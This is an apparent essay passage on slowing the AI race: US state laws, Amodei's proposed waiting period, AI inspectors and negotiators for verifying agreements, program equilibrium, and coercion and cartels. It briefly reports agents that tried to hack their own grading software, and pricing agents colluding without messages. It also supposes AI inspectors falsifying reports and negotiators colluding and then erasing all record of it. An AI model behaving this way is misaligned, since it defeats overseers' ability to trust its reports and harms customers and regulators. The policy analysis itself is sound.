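Existing state laws do much less than this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), about as much revenue as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

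Neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI, but both may make caution easier, because companies can read what their rivals say they do in published frameworks, and whistleblowers can reveal when those statements are false. This helps most if the companies are in a stag hunt. But companies write their own frameworks. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and kept its own separate policy, and he worries that any company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much.

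*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period to slow AI development directly. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. A company that waited alone would give its rivals extra research time with every new model, but a law that made all of them wait would remove that disadvantage.

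Some people suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that big laboratories can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules, according to Freedom Bunker. He also asked who would oversee the officials with the power to shut AI down.

Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the complaint, though any that caught up would have to meet the same requirements. The waiting period might favour followers, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and the leader will usually build those first. The worry about officials is harder to answer. The AI Futures Project notes that a government could use case-by-case judgements of risk to punish a company it disliked, whereas a fixed limit on computing power would treat all frontier companies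 alike.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would write rules much like those of California and New York into federal law and permanently stop states from enforcing their own. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that enforcement would depend on one federal official, and nobody else could enforce the rules if that official were not interested.

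### Could AI make agreements easier?

AI could make cheating easier to detect. An AI inspector could read every record of how a company used its computers, which would take people far too long, and report only whether the company had kept its promise. This could ease the dispute between evaluators and companies over trade secrets. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend developing verification technology now so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements later.

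But each side would have to trust the inspector. China would be unlikely to let an American model read its laboratories' records unless it was sure the model wasn't also spying. The inspector might also be unreliable. The agents in the Hugging Face accident tried to hack the software that was grading them, and an inspector that behaved similarly could falsify its reports.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, have suggested that rivals use AI negotiators. Each side would tell its negotiator its secrets, the negotiators would work out a deal, and both would then forget everything except the terms. This could help two states that might otherwise fight because one cannot prove its strength without revealing how its weapons work.

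The negotiators would need evidence as well as claims, since a state could lie to its own negotiator to get better terms. The terms might also reveal a secret. In the earlier example of two states dividing a province, B does not know whether A would lose 0.1 or nothing by going to war. If the negotiators give A only 0.4, B learns that A would have lost 0.1. A state with an embarrassing secret might therefore refuse to take part, but refusing would make the other side suspicious. Forgetful negotiators would not solve a commitment problem, because a state that grows stronger could still break the deal.

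Researchers in cooperative AI, who study how AI systems can work together, have looked for ways to make promises binding. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who hand their decisions to programs that can read each other's code. Suppose both firms in the race use a program that is careful if the other firm's program is an exact copy and goes fast otherwise. Both firms are then careful, and each can expect 42.5. If one firm switched to a program that always goes fast, its rival would go fast too, and the firm would get 20 instead of the 47 it hoped for. Neither firm therefore has a reason to switch, even though the original game was a prisoner's dilemma.

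Requiring an exact copy is fragile, since one extra space in the code would start a race. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more flexible program that usually simulates the other program and copies its choice. With a small probability, it instead cooperates without running the simulation, which stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

Firms and states could let a published program make particular decisions, such as when to start a training run, though they cannot publish their whole decision-making as code. Rivals would need to know that the program really controlled the decision and that nobody could switch it off. If the program were a large AI model, rivals could not reliably predict what it would do by reading its parameters.

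### Threats and cartels

A tool that makes promises believable also makes threats believable. Suppose each firm in the two-firm race would lose 200 in a disaster, so that each can expect 37.5 if both are careful and 0 if both race. Firm A installs a program that nobody can change and that will race unless firm B pays A 20. If B refuses, the best it can do is race too, which is worth 0. If B pays, both are careful and B keeps 17.5, so B pays and A ends up with 57.5. Without the program, B could refuse to pay and still be careful, because A would then do better by being careful too. If both firms installed programs that raced unless paid and never paid the other firm, they would race and both get nothing.

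*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, warns that the skills that help AI systems cooperate could also help them coerce outsiders or collude against them. The pricing agents that Fish and her co-authors tested kept prices high without exchanging messages. AI negotiators that could share their owners' costs and plans would probably be better at keeping prices high, and if their memory of the conversation were then erased, investigators would find no record of it.

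Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring companies to publish the terms of any deal their agents make. Companies that agreed to slow down would lose little, because outsiders have to know the terms anyway to check compliance. A price-fixing agreement would be much harder to sustain once customers and prosecutors could read it. Publication would do less to prevent extortion, because a threat can work just as well when everybody knows about it.
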